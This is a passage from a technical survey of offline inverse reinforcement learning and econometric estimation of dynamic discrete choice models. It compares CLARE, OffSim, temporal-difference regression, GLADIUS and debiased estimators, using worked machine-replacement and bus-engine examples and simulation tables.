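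The familiar first two terms lower the reward on simulated behaviour and raise it on the demonstrator's. The third raises or lowers it on individual records, from the demonstrator or anyone else, according to a weight $w(s,a)$. The last term, $\psi$, stops rewards from growing without limit, and $Z = 1 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{all records}}[w]$ balances the total weight raising the reward against the total weight lowering it.

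The weights come from a bound on how much worse the learned policy can do than the demonstrator in the real world. The first part of the bound grows with the model's error in the states that the policy visits *in simulation*, whereas Lemma 2 above involves only the demonstrator's states. The second part grows as the policy departs from the demonstrator's recorded behaviour. Moving a small amount of the policy's time from one state-action pair to another increases the second part by at most twice that amount, so the move is worth making when it reduces the first part by more than that. Under the ideal weights that Yue and colleagues derive from this rule, the policy abandons pairs where the model is much worse than at its best and spends the time where the model is most accurate.

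The true model error is unknown, so the working version uses the spread of the ensemble's predictions instead and compares it with a threshold $u$ chosen by the user. A demonstrator record above the threshold gets a negative weight that exactly cancels its ordinary contribution. The method then divides that record's ordinary weight equally among all records below the threshold, whatever their source. Records from other sources above the threshold get no weight.

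Suppose there are 10,000 demonstrator records and 10,000 from a mediocre performer, with 2,000 of each above the threshold. A fifth of the demonstrator's weight is redistributed equally among the other 16,000 records. Half of these come from the mediocre performer, so the policy's target becomes a mixture of 90 per cent demonstrator and 10 per cent mediocre behaviour.

Zeng and colleagues object that when demonstrations are scarce, CLARE ends up imitating the whole pool of records, including the poor ones. The formula partly supports this objection. With 5,000 demonstrator records and a million others, nearly all the redistributed weight goes to the others, but only the demonstrator's share above the threshold is redistributed, so a lenient threshold keeps the target close to the demonstrator. Yue and colleagues found that stricter thresholds worked better, but they tested this on demonstrator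 records alone. Any redistributed weight therefore stayed with the demonstrator, and the test could not have revealed the problem that Zeng and colleagues describe.

As measures of preference, the two methods tend to err in opposite directions. Offline ML-IRL keeps the penalty outside the reward, so the fitted reward may be too high in uncertain places. CLARE lowers the reward there, so a demonstrator who willingly visited such places will appear to dislike them. Yue and colleagues report that policies trained in the real environment on CLARE's reward were more stable than policies trained on the true reward, which they attribute to the built-in caution. This caution is useful in a reward for training robots, but it means that CLARE has not recovered the demonstrator's own reward.

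### Training the simulator against the reward

Ahn, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *OffSim*, give up the separation between the two estimates. OffSim trains the transition model and the reward together and leaves the policy until afterwards. Its reward $r(s,s')$ depends on the state before and the state after, without the action. During training, the reward rises on transitions from the records and falls on transitions that the model generates from the same starting states and actions. The transition model, for its part, tries to generate transitions that earn a high reward while keeping its predictions as spread out as possible. Its objective is

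$$\max_{\hat p}\;\; \alpha\,H(\hat p) + \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\,[r(s,s')],$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the predicted next state and $\alpha$ sets its importance. Ahn and colleagues want a high-entropy model so that it does not fit the recorded transitions too closely and copes better with actions that the demonstrator never took. In their tests on a simulated running robot, models with a wider spread led to better policies than models with a narrow one. In Offline ML-IRL, by contrast, a wide spread is what triggers the penalty.

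The objective has a strange consequence. For a given reward, the transition model that maximises it is

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,a) = \frac{\exp\{r(s,s')/\alpha\}}{\sum_{s''}\exp\{r(s,s'')/\alpha\}},$$

and the action does not appear on the right-hand side. A perfectly trained simulator would therefore ignore what the policy does. The reward has a related problem, because both the real and the generated transitions start from the demonstrator's own actions. Training compares what happened next with what the model says would happen next, and never compares an action that the demonstrator chose with one that the demonstrator turned down. The fitted reward is high for transitions that are *common* after a given state, which need not be the ones that the demonstrator wanted.

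The policies that Ahn and colleagues trained this way still scored well on the usual robot benchmarks. This may be partly because policy training includes a separate term that pulls the policy towards the demonstrator's recorded actions, so the policy can succeed without an accurate reward. An extended version, OffSim+, does add information about quality. It uses records from both the demonstrator and weaker performers, and requires the demonstrator's transitions to earn a higher average reward by a set margin. The analyst has to supply this information by specifying in advance which records are the good ones.

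## The case for recovering the reward without a transition model

Much of the work in OffSim and the methods before it goes into predicting the next state, but the reward equation uses only the average future value after each action, which is one number for each state and action. A full transition model gives a probability for every possible next state, and averaging discards most of that detail. Researchers who do without a model argue that estimating the whole distribution is unnecessarily hard, and infeasible when there are many states.

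In *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) simulate a firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market. Its state combines five outside conditions, each with six possible values, and whether the firm operated last period, which makes 15,552 states. With two actions, a complete table of transition probabilities has about 480 million entries, while a table of average future values has 31,104. The simulated data contain 3,000 transitions, far too few to fill either table by counting, so any method has to borrow information from similar states. But an analyst who works without a transition model has far fewer entries to estimate.

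Economists usually assume a formula rather than trying to fill the larger table. For example, they may assume that each condition drifts back towards its average with normally distributed noise. Adusumilli and Eckardt object that such a formula involves many choices, such as which variables affect which, and that the estimated preferences may depend on them. Kang and colleagues argue that the data needed to learn a transition model grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Using a transition model also adds computation. Rawat and Rust observe that when there are few actions, most of the work of solving a decision problem goes into calculating these averages and interpolating $V$ between states.

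With few states and plenty of records, the two approaches are the same calculation. Suppose the owner in the two-state example kept a good machine 100 times, and it became worn 20 of those times. A model-based analyst estimates a wear probability of 0.2 and computes $0.8 \times (-6.97) + 0.2 \times (-8.58) = -7.30$. A model-free analyst averages $V(s')$ over the 100 records and also gets $-7.30$. The approaches differ only when the analyst has to smooth across states, because the model-based analyst smooths the transition probabilities, while the model-free analyst smooths the average of $V(s')$.

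The model-free analyst starts with a smaller task but has to run the regression again if $V$ changes, because a regression gives the average of only one function of the next state. A transition model gives the average of any such function.

### Least squares in place of transition probabilities

Adusumilli and Eckardt start from the two-step method of Hotz and Miller, in which $R_j(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total of feature $j$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The original method computes it from estimated transition and choice probabilities. The same recursion also works as a statement about averages in the data:

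$$R_j(s,a) = f_j(s,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[R_j(s',a')\mid s,a].$$

Each record of a state, an action, the next state and the next action gives one sample of the quantity inside the expectation. For any candidate $R_j$, the temporal-difference error is $f_j(s,a) + \beta R_j(s',a') - R_j(s,a)$. Under the right $R_j$, this error averages to zero for every state and action, though it is rarely zero in a single record because the next state is partly random.

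To use this, the analyst picks a set of basis functions $\phi(s,a)$, such as powers of the state variables and their products with the action, and approximates $R_j$ by a weighted sum $\phi(s,a)^\top\omega_j$. The weights have to make the temporal-difference error average to zero when multiplied by each basis function:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum \phi(s,a)\,\big[f_j(s,a) + \beta\,\phi(s',a')^\top\omega_j - \phi(s,a)^\top\omega_j\big] = 0.$$

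This is a set of linear equations with the solution

$$\hat\omega_j = \Big[\sum \phi(s,a)\,\{\phi(s,a) - \beta\,\phi(s',a')\}^\top\Big]^{-1} \sum \phi(s,a)\,f_j(s,a).$$

With $\beta = 0$, it would be an ordinary least-squares regression of the feature on the basis functions. The matrix has one row per basis function rather than one per state, so for the simulated firm it has only 16 or 17 rows. If the analyst uses a separate basis function for each state and action, the result is identical to the Hotz–Miller estimate with counted probabilities.

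A second regression of the same kind, with $-\beta\log\hat\pi(a'\mid s')$ in place of the feature, estimates the expected total of future private shocks, $Q_\varepsilon(s,a)$. This requires an estimate $\hat\pi$ of the choice probabilities, but small errors in it have little effect. The average of $-\log\hat\pi$ over the demonstrator's choices is lowest when $\hat\pi$ is correct, and it changes little near that minimum. If the owner replaces a good machine 10 per cent of the time and the analyst's estimate is 12 per cent, the average shock changes by only 0.6 per cent.

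The estimates $\hat R_j$ and $\hat Q_\varepsilon$ then go into the softmax choice probabilities, and a logit regression gives $\theta$, as in the Hotz–Miller method. When the states are continuous, errors in these estimates slow the convergence of $\theta$, so Adusumilli and Eckardt add a correction term to restore the usual rate.

The regression saves even more work in games between firms. A model-based analyst has to average over everything the rivals might do, whereas the regression uses the recorded next state, which already reflects what they did.

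The estimates can be sensitive to the choice of basis functions. Before any sampling error, the error in $R_j$ can be up to $1/(1-\beta)$ times that of the best possible fit with the chosen functions, which is 20 times when $\beta = 0.95$. In a simulated game with five firms, Adusumilli and Eckardt estimated how much each firm loses when rivals enter, a parameter whose true value was 1. With data on 1,000 markets, the average estimate was 0.90 with quadratic basis functions, 0.69 with cubic ones and 0.51 with quartic ones. With 3,000 markets, the averages were 0.96, 0.89 and 0.82. They describe the choice of functions as having only a small effect, which is true of some of the other parameters but hardly of this one.

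In a second version, approximate value iteration, the analyst doesn't have to choose basis functions. The analyst starts with a guess for $R_j$, computes $f_j(s,a) + \beta R_j(s',a')$ for every record, and trains any prediction method to predict that number from $s$ and $a$. The prediction becomes the next guess. The simulations used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and repeated the procedure 20 times. With $\beta = 0.95$, up to 38 per cent of the error in the first guess can remain, so a good first guess matters. Adusumilli and Eckardt recommend using the feature's average in the data, divided by $1-\beta$, as the first guess.

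Kang and colleagues call this second version unstable because repeated fitting of this kind can diverge, even with unlimited data and a class of functions that contains the right answer. Adusumilli and Eckardt prove that theirs converges, but they make the stronger assumption that the prediction method can approximate the result of every update as well as the final answer. This assumption may hold for a flexible method with plenty of data, but often fails for a small set of fixed functions.

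### Precision compared with maximum likelihood

Adusumilli and Eckardt accept that full maximum likelihood, which estimates the reward and the transition formula together, is more precise than their estimator whenever the transitions follow a formula with a fixed set of parameters. It remains more precise when the formula is made richer.

However, they say that hardly anyone uses full maximum likelihood. The usual version of the nested fixed-point method and the repeated procedure of Aguirregabiria and Mira both fit the transition formula first and then hold it fixed. If the analyst knows the transitions exactly, both methods are equivalent to full maximum likelihood and more precise than the temporal-difference estimator. As the formula gains parameters, errors in estimating them carry over into the reward estimate, and at some point the temporal-difference estimator becomes more precise.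 With no formula at all, the error of the two older methods no longer shrinks with the square root of the sample size, while that of the corrected temporal-difference estimator still does.

Adusumilli and Eckardt argue this from theory and do not simulate it, so their results do not show how rich a formula has to be before the ranking changes. Their simulation of the single firm instead compares the least-squares step and random forests with the standard two-step method, which sorts states into cells and estimates probabilities by counting within each cell. Over 1,000 simulated data sets, the squared errors of the seven reward parameters added up to an average of 0.090 with the least-squares step, 0.067 with random forests and 1.109 with the two-step method. The least-squares step took a third of a second, the two-step method about one second and the random forests 45 seconds.

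The two-step method did badly partly because its cells were so coarse. To avoid empty cells, Adusumilli and Eckardt reduced the five outside conditions to four yes-or-no variables. The conditions actually followed simple autoregressive processes, in which each value depends on the previous one plus noise, but the comparison did not include a model-based estimator that fitted those processes. The result is therefore good evidence against crude cells but little evidence about how a sensible transition formula would perform.

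### A likelihood and a Bellman error

Adusumilli and Eckardt still require the analyst to list the features that enter the reward. Kang and colleagues drop this requirement in GLADIUS, which represents $Q$ with a neural network and can recover a reward of any shape, but needs an anchor action, $a_s$.

Let $\pi_Q$ be the softmax choice probabilities implied by a candidate $Q$, and let $V_Q$ be the log of the sum of exponentials of $Q$. The Bellman error at the anchor is

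$$B_Q(s) = r(s,a_s) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[V_Q(s')\mid s,a_s] - Q(s,a_s),$$

and the goal is to find

$$\min_Q\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\pi_Q(a\mid s) + \mathbf{1}\{a=a_s\}\,B_Q(s)^2\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{a=a_s\}$ is 1 when the demonstrator took the anchor action and 0 otherwise. The first term fits $Q$ to the recorded choices, which fixes the differences in value between actions. The second term fixes the level of $Q$ in each state. It applies only to the anchor action because the rewards of the other actions are still unknown. A single minimisation over both terms carries out the anchor inversion.

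With unlimited data, the true $Q$ minimises both terms, so anything that minimises their sum must also minimise each term, without the compromise that adding two goals usually forces. Kang and colleagues prove that the solution is unique in every state the demonstrator can reach.

Rawat and Rust show that the Bellman error can be small even when the values are far off. Adding a constant $C$ to the true value function changes the Bellman error by only $(1-\beta)C$, so with $\beta = 0.95$, values that are all too high by 10 leave an error of just 0.5. This matters less for reward recovery, because the same shift moves the recovered rewards by only 0.5.

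### Why squared temporal-difference errors give the wrong answer

The analyst cannot compute $B_Q(s)$ directly, because it contains an average over next states and each record shows only one. What the analyst can compute is the temporal-difference error, $\delta = r(s,a_s) + \beta V_Q(s') - Q(s,a_s)$. Its average over next states equals the Bellman error, so squaring it and minimising the result looks reasonable. But squaring comes before averaging here, and that adds a variance:

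$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2\mid s,a_s] = B_Q(s)^2 + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(V_Q(s')\mid s,a_s\big).$$

More data will not remove the second term, so an analyst who minimises squared temporal-difference errors gets a $Q$ that makes the possible next states look too similar in value. With two independent next states from the same starting point, the analyst could multiply the two errors together and the noise would average out. Records of real behaviour almost never contain such pairs. Researchers call this the double-sampling problem.

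The two-state machine example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose the analyst now knows the cost of running a machine ($-0.51$ for a good one and $-1.55$ for a worn one, from the earlier results) and wants to recover the cost of replacing it. Keeping is now the anchor, and the next state of a good machine that the owner keeps is random. At the true $Q$, the Bellman error is zero everywhere, but the squared temporal-difference error after keeping a good machine still averages 0.34.

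An analyst with unlimited records could fit the choice probabilities first, then hold them fixed while minimising the squared temporal-difference errors. This reduces the gap in value between a good and a worn machine from 1.61 to 0.15. The fitted model still reproduces the owner's choices perfectly, because the first step fixed them. But the estimated reward is $-1.34$ for replacing a worn machine and $-2.81$ for replacing a good one, when both are really $-3$. These wrong estimates have about a tenth of the squared error of the correct rewards, so an analyst comparing them by this error would choose the wrong ones. Fitting the choices and minimising the squared errors in a single step would distort the fitted choices as well.

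The least-squares step of Adusumilli and Eckardt does not have this bias towards flat value functions, because its condition multiplies the temporal-difference error by the basis functions instead of squaring it. However, they suggest using the squared error to choose how many basis functions to include, which could introduce the same bias. In their simulated game, this method selected the quadratic functions, which were also the most accurate.

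### A second network for the average

Kang and colleagues remove the variance by estimating it and subtracting it. They train a second network, $\zeta(s,a)$, to predict $V_Q(s')$ from the current state and action. The best possible prediction is the average $\mathbb{E}[V_Q(s')\mid s,a]$, and the mean squared error that remains is exactly the unwanted variance. So

$$B_Q(s)^2 = \mathbb{E}[\delta^2\mid s,a_s] - \beta^2\min_{\zeta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\{V_Q(s')-\zeta\}^2\mid s,a_s\big].$$

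In the machine example, the best prediction after keeping a good machine is $-7.30$. The remaining prediction error, multiplied by $\beta^2$, is 0.34. Subtracting this from the squared Bellman error gives zero, as it should.

GLADIUS alternates between the two networks. It first holds $Q$ fixed and adjusts $\zeta$ to predict $V_Q(s')$ better on a batch of records. Then it holds $\zeta$ fixed and adjusts $Q$ to reduce the negative log-likelihood plus, for records of the anchor action, $\delta^2 - \beta^2\{V_Q(s')-\zeta(s,a)\}^2$. An inaccurate $\zeta$ subtracts too much, so the second network has to keep up with the first. When training ends, the reward is

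$$\hat r(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \beta\,\hat\zeta(s,a).$$

The second network therefore fully replaces the transition model by supplying the average future value after every action, including those whose rewards the analyst wants to find. If each action has only one possible outcome, there is no variance to remove, and the algorithm needs only the $Q$ network.

### What the convergence rates assume

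Kang and colleagues prove that the typical error in $Q$, averaged over the states and actions in the demonstrator's behaviour, shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$ with $N$ records and, at best, $T^{-1/4}$ with $T$ training steps. Cutting the error by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many records and at least 10,000 times as many steps. The rate in $N$ is usual for a model with a fixed number of parameters but surprisingly good for a neural network.

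The proof assumes that the $Q$ network can represent the true $Q$, that a nearly minimal objective implies a nearly correct $Q$, and that the training steps shrink on a particular schedule. It also assumes that small changes to the network's parameters can move its outputs at the sampled points in any combination of directions. This last condition replaces convexity, which neural network objectives generally lack. Kang and colleagues use it to derive the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which means that the slope is steep wherever the objective is far from its minimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a bad solution.

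Moving every output independently requires at least as many parameters as outputs, so the $Q$ network needs at least one parameter for each combination of a sampled state and an action. Very wide networks meet this condition, but when states are continuous, each state may appear only once in the data. In that case, a second network that flexible can set $\zeta(s,a)$ equal to the single value of $V_Q(s')$ recorded for that state and action. Its prediction error is then zero, so nothing is subtracted and the objective is again the biased squared temporal-difference error.

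The theorem does not rule this out, because one of its constants grows as the share of records at the least-sampled point falls. When every state is new, that share is $1/N$, so the constant grows with $N$ and can cancel the improvement from adding records. In practice, the correction works only if the second network smooths over similar states, so the analyst must limit that network's flexibility. The theorem's $N^{-1/2}$ rate is most believable when the same states come up repeatedly.

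### Matching behaviour without the right values

Another family of model-free methods aims to match the demonstrator's *occupancy*, the discounted frequency of its visits to each state and action. Kang and colleagues trace this family to generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL searches for a reward that separates the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, and trains the learner until no such reward remains. IQ-Learn, a later method by Divyansh Garg and colleagues, replaces this adversarial training with a simpler problem by optimising $Q$ directly. AIRL, a related adversarial method, also tries to separate the reward from shaping.

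Kang and colleagues prove that such methods drive the *average* Bellman error over the demonstrator's visits to zero, which can happen even when the errors in individual states are not zero. If the Bellman error is $+2$ in a state that accounts for a third of the visits and $-1$ in every other state, the average is zero, but a reward computed from that $Q$ would be wrong in every state.

Any $Q$ satisfies the soft Bellman equation for *some* reward, since the analyst can always define the reward as $Q(s,a) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[V_Q(s')\mid s,a]$. But the $Q$ from occupancy matching can violate the equation with the demonstrator's true reward. This hardly matters for imitation. In a simulated game of landing a spacecraft, IQ-Learn with ten demonstration runs scored 105 per cent of the demonstrator's average, and behavioural cloning, which just fits $Q$ to the choices, scored 107 per cent. The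 same two methods did very badly when Kang and colleagues used them to recover rewards.

### The bus-engine experiments

That test uses a simulated version of Rust's bus-engine problem. Each bus starts at mileage 1 on a scale from 1 to 20 and runs for 100 periods. Keeping the engine costs an amount equal to the mileage, which then rises by 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. Replacing the engine costs 5 and resets the mileage to 1. The discount factor is 0.95. Kang and colleagues trained each method on 80 per cent of the buses and measured the average percentage error in the recovered reward on the records of the remaining buses.

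The nested fixed-point method and Zeng and colleagues' Offline ML-IRL were given the exact transition probabilities and the fact that the cost of keeping an engine is proportional to mileage. GLADIUS was given neither, and used small networks with two hidden layers of ten units. SAmQ, an earlier model-free method that groups similar states before solving for their values, ran out of memory on the two largest data sets.

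| Buses | Nested fixed point | Offline ML-IRL | GLADIUS | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62% | 3.62% | 3.44% | 4.92% | 114.13% | 80.55% |
| 250 | 1.37% | 1.10% | 0.84% | 3.65% | 112.86% | 72.04% |
| 500 | 0.90% | 0.84% | 0.55% | 3.13% | 113.27% | 71.92% |
| 1,000 | 0.71% | 0.64% | 0.52% | 1.55% | 112.98% | 72.17% |
| 2,500 | 0.68% | 0.62% | 0.13% | – | 111.77% | 62.61% |
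| 5,000 | 0.40% | 0.43% | 0.12% | – | 119.18% | 46.45% |

IQ-Learn's error was above 100 per cent, which is worse than guessing a reward of zero everywhere, and a hundred times more data did not help. Part of the reason is that neither IQ-Learn nor behavioural cloning uses an anchor. Without one, no method can tell the true reward from the rest of its shaping family, however well it handles the Bellman equation.

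GLADIUS beat the two methods that used exact transitions, which is surprising because, in large samples, maximum likelihood with the right formula should be at least as precise as any other standard estimator with the same information. Kang and colleagues point out that most records come from low mileages, where GLADIUS was slightly more accurate, although it was less accurate at mileages that rarely appear in the records.

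A simpler explanation is that GLADIUS was given the replacement cost, while the nested method had to estimate it. In the run with 1,000 buses, GLADIUS's fitted reward for replacement is within 0.02 of $-5$ at every mileage, which indicates that replacement was the anchor and that the analyst supplied its cost. The nested method estimated the cost at 5.03. Replacements make up 43 per cent of the test records in that run, and for these GLADIUS only had to return the supplied value. Giving the nested method the replacement cost would make the comparison fairer and leave that method with only one number to estimate.

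The experiment also cannot measure the harm from estimating a transition model, since neither model-based method had to estimate one. It supports the narrower conclusion that, with data from a few hundred buses and a correct anchor, a model-free method can recover rewards to within about 1 per cent without knowing the transitions.

The engine-replacement test also barely exercises the part of GLADIUS that removes the variance. Replacement always resets the mileage to 1, so there is no variance to remove when replacement is the anchor. The second network still matters for recovering the cost of keeping an engine, but dropping the correction from the objective should have made almost no difference. A harder test would use an anchor with uncertain consequences, like keeping a good machine in the example above.

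### Adding irrelevant variables

The argument for model-free methods is strongest when there are too many states to model, so Kang and colleagues also added up to 100 extra variables to each bus's state. Each variable is a random whole number from $-10$ to 10, redrawn every period. With 100 of them, there are more than $10^{130}$ possible states, too many for the exact model-based methods to run. The errors below come from data on 1,000 buses.

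| Added variables | GLADIUS | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.24% | 1.79% | 112.0% | 150.9% |
| 5 | 2.51% | 2.77% | 192.2% | 171.1% |
| 20 | 6.07% | – | 180.1% | 180.0% |
| 50 | 9.76% | – | 282.2% | 205.1% |
| 100 | 11.35% | – | 321.1% | 288.8% |

GLADIUS's error rose from 0.52 per cent with no extra variables to 11.35 per cent with 100. This increase is large, but much smaller than the growth in the number of states. The convergence theorem also does not cover these runs. Almost every recorded state is new, so the training data contain about 160,000 combinations of state and action, while a network with ten units per layer has only around 1,200 parameters if each variable enters as one number. Having so few parameters forces the network to smooth its estimates, which probably helped it.

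The added variables affected neither the reward nor the mileage, so GLADIUS had to learn to ignore them. This is useful when analysts don't know which of their variables matter. But the problem was easier than the number of possible states suggests, because the demonstrator's behaviour still depended on a single number between 1 and 20. A model-based analyst could also avoid a table with $10^{130}$ rows. Each extra variable is independent of everything else, so a transition model could treat the variables separately and describe each with a few numbers. These runs do not include the harder case for both approaches, where many variables jointly determine how fast an engine wears out.

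## The case for combining a model with corrections for its errors

When many variables jointly determine how fast an engine wears out, a transition model and a regression for average future value will both be somewhat wrong. Some econometricians and statisticians therefore estimate the difficult parts with any flexible method, then correct the final estimate so that small errors in those parts barely affect it. This correction works with or without an explicit transition model.

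### How first-order errors cancel

Suppose the analyst of the two-state machine wants to know the discounted number of periods in which the owner will run a worn machine, starting from a good one. The Hotz–Miller method needs totals like this for its regression. Let $R(s)$ be the total when the owner starts in state $s$. With the true wear probability of 0.2, $R(\text{good})$ is 1.14. If the analyst's model uses 0.25 instead, perhaps because it smooths over several makes of machine, $R(\text{good})$ is 1.35, which is 18 per cent too high.

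The analyst can check this answer, $\hat R$, against the records. Each recorded step has a temporal-difference error, $f + \beta \hat R(s') - \hat R(s)$, where $f$ is 1 if the owner ran a worn machine in that period and 0 otherwise. Let $B(s)$ be the average of these errors in state $s$. With plenty of records, $B(\text{worn})$ is zero and $B(\text{good})$ is $-0.027$, because real machines wear out less often than the model predicts. Each visit to the good state therefore adds 0.027 too much to the total. If $d(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $s$, the true answer is exactly

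$$R(\text{good}) = \hat R(\text{good}) + \sum_s d(s)\,B(s).$$

The analyst doesn't know $d$ either and has to use an estimate, $\hat d$. The corrected answer is then wrong by

$$\sum_s \{\hat d(s) - d(s)\}\,B(s).$$

The error left after correction is the product of two errors, one in the visit counts and one in $\hat R$. The true visit count $d(\text{good})$ is 7.72, and the faulty model gives 7.31. Even with visit counts from this model, the corrected answer is 1.149 against a true 1.138, so the error falls from 18 per cent to 1 per cent. If the model's wear probability were 0.225, half as far from the true value as it is now, the uncorrected error would halve but the corrected error would fall to about a quarter of its size.

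With only two states, the analyst could count how often machines wear out. The correction is useful when there are too many states for such counting and every estimate involves some smoothing.

Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality, after Jerzy Neyman. Let $\theta$ be the quantity of interest and $\eta$ everything the analyst has to estimate on the way to it. The analyst finds $\theta$ by setting the average of some function $m(\text{data};\theta,\eta)$ to zero. The equation is orthogonal if

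$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \eta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[m(\text{data};\theta_0,\eta)\big]\Big|_{\eta=\eta_0} = 0,$$

where $\theta_0$ and $\eta_0$ are the true values. A small error in $\eta$ then has no first-order effect on $\theta$, and only squares and products of errors remain.

### Choice probabilities at the top of a hill

Aguirregabiria and Mira came across a case of this in 2002, in their procedure for re-estimating the choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust explain this result as Neyman orthogonality. The derivatives of the value function with respect to the choice probabilities (its Jacobian) are all zero at the solution, because the demonstrator's choice probabilities maximise the total of rewards and private shocks.

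In the machine example, the owner replaces a good machine 10 per cent of the time. An analyst who estimates this rate at 12 per cent, and values the owner's behaviour accordingly, gets $-6.99$ for a good machine instead of $-6.97$, an error of 0.016. An estimate of 14 per cent doubles the error in the replacement rate and roughly quadruples the error in the value, to 0.06.

The wear probability lacks this protection because nobody chose it to maximise anything, so an error in $\hat p$ affects the value function at first order. Games between firms raise a similar difficulty, because each firm's value depends on the choices of rivals who are maximising something else. Dearing and Blevins (2025), in *Efficient and Convergent Sequential Pseudo-Likelihood Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*, address this by updating all the players' values jointly instead of updating each player's response to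 the others.

Adusumilli and Eckardt need a broader correction for continuous states, because their temporal-difference regressions also contain an implicit estimate of the transitions. The logit regression normally solves an equation that sets the slope of the log-likelihood to zero. In the third stage of their method, they add a weighted average of the temporal-difference errors to this equation, choosing the weights to cancel the first-order effect of errors in $\hat R_j$ and $\hat Q_\varepsilon$. A temporal-difference error at one state and action also distorts the estimated values of the states and actions that lead there, so each weight includes the discounted weights of earlier states and actions.

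They combine this with cross-fitting, in which they estimate the preliminary functions on one part of the data, evaluate the corrected equation on another, and then swap the parts. Otherwise a flexible regression could fit the noise in the same records used to evaluate the equation, and the temporal-difference errors would look smaller than they are. The software package econirl includes a public implementation of both steps.

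If the true reward depends on a feature the analyst left out, the third stage precisely estimates the parameters of the wrong model.

### Debiased inverse reinforcement learning

van der Laan and colleagues, in the November 2026 revision of their paper, do without a list of features and allow a reward of any shape. They still assume softmax choices and a known discount factor. Under these assumptions, the quantities they estimate depend on only two unknown functions: the behaviour policy $\pi$, meaning the demonstrator's choice probabilities, and the transition kernel $p$, which is their name for the transition probabilities.

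When comparing decision rules in the same environment, an analyst can use $\log\pi$, the log of the behaviour policy, in place of the reward. The transition kernel determines which states a decision rule leads to and how much future reward follows. Recovering the reward itself through the anchor inversion also requires the kernel. Errors in the policy and the kernel require separate corrections.

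Take the value of a fixed decision rule $\mu(a\mid s)$, with $\log\pi$ as the reward. Their estimator is

$$\hat\psi = \operatorname{mean}\big[\hat V(s_0)\big] + \operatorname{mean}\Big[\hat\rho(s)\,\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}\big\{\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)+\beta\hat V(s')-\hat Q(s,a)\big\}\Big] + \operatorname{mean}\Big[\hat\rho(s)\Big\{\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}-1\Big\}\Big].$$

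Here $\hat Q$ and $\hat V$ are estimated values under the rule $\mu$, without the entropy bonus, and $s_0$ is a starting state. The ratio $\hat\rho(s)$ compares the rule's discounted visits to $s$ with how common $s$ is in the records. The middle term is the correction from the machine example, reweighted to match the rule under evaluation.

The last term corrects the reward. It averages to zero when $\hat\pi$ is correct, because the average of $\mu/\pi$ over the demonstrator's choices is one. Suppose the rule is always to replace a good machine, and the analyst estimates the owner's replacement rate at 12 per cent when it is actually 10. The substitute reward, $\log\hat\pi$, is then too high by 0.182. The correction is $0.10/0.12 - 1 = -0.167$, which leaves an error of 0.016.

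This estimator doesn't require an explicit transition model. A regression on recorded transitions can supply $\hat Q$, and other methods can estimate $\hat\rho$ directly. The general version of the theory does use an estimated kernel, which can come from a learned simulator like those model-based researchers train. In both cases the correction compares predictions with recorded next states.

One version of van der Laan and colleagues' method also summarizes the reward itself. After the analyst chooses an anchor, it estimates the weighted sum of features that best approximates the recovered reward. In the bus problem, one of these weights could be the replacement cost. The true reward doesn't have to be a sum of those features, whereas Adusumilli and Eckardt's method assumes it is.

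### When the confidence intervals are valid

The usual 95 per cent interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, is valid in large samples if the remaining errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of independent trajectories. Those errors are products of the errors in two estimates, so they shrink fast enough if the error in each estimate shrinks slightly faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Halving an error takes 16 times as much data at the $n^{-1/4}$ rate, compared with four times as much at the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate.

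The theory places a stricter requirement on the estimate of the behaviour policy than on the estimate of the transitions. Good estimates of $\hat\rho$ and $\hat\pi$ can offset a poor estimate of $\hat Q$. But an error in $\log\hat\pi$ also enters as a square, which no other estimate can offset, so the estimated behaviour policy has to meet the $n^{-1/4}$ rate however accurate the other estimates are. An analyst with limited time should therefore take particular care in modelling the behaviour policy, even though the transitions usually get more attention.

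The analyst also has to fit the preliminary estimates on separate trajectories or use cross-fitting over whole trajectories, and every action must have at least some minimum probability in every state. The theorems further assume that any state can follow any state and action, with a probability density above a fixed minimum. The two-state machine breaks this condition, because a worn machine never becomes good unless the owner replaces it. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. Van der Laan and colleagues themselves apply the method to illnesses, which also break the condition because day four always follows day three.

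### Simulations and two old surveys

The simulations use two continuous state variables, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The plug-in estimate in the table omits the corrections. Coverage is the share of the 300 simulated data sets in which the 95 per cent interval contained the true value, and the typical error is the root mean squared error.

| Target | Transitions | Plug-in bias | Corrected bias | Plug-in typical error | Corrected typical error | Coverage |
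|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed decision rule | 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.120 | 0.118 | 93.7% |
| Fixed decision rule | 5,000 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.110 | 0.084 | 91.3% |
| Fixed decision rule | 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 0.095 | 0.051 | 97.0% |
| Best response after losing an action | 2,500 | 0.115 | −0.028 | 0.130 | 0.072 | 90.0% |
| Best response after losing an action | 5,000 | 0.083 | −0.013 | 0.093 | 0.047 | 91.3% |
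| Best response after losing an action | 10,000 | 0.064 | −0.009 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 94.3% |

For the fixed rule, the plug-in bias grew with the sample size, probably because the value estimates used quadratic functions, which cannot represent the true values however many records there are. The corrected bias kept falling. With 300 data sets, chance alone can move coverage two or three points from 95 per cent, but it is unlikely to explain coverage of 90.0 and 91.3 per cent, so the intervals are somewhat too narrow in the smaller samples.

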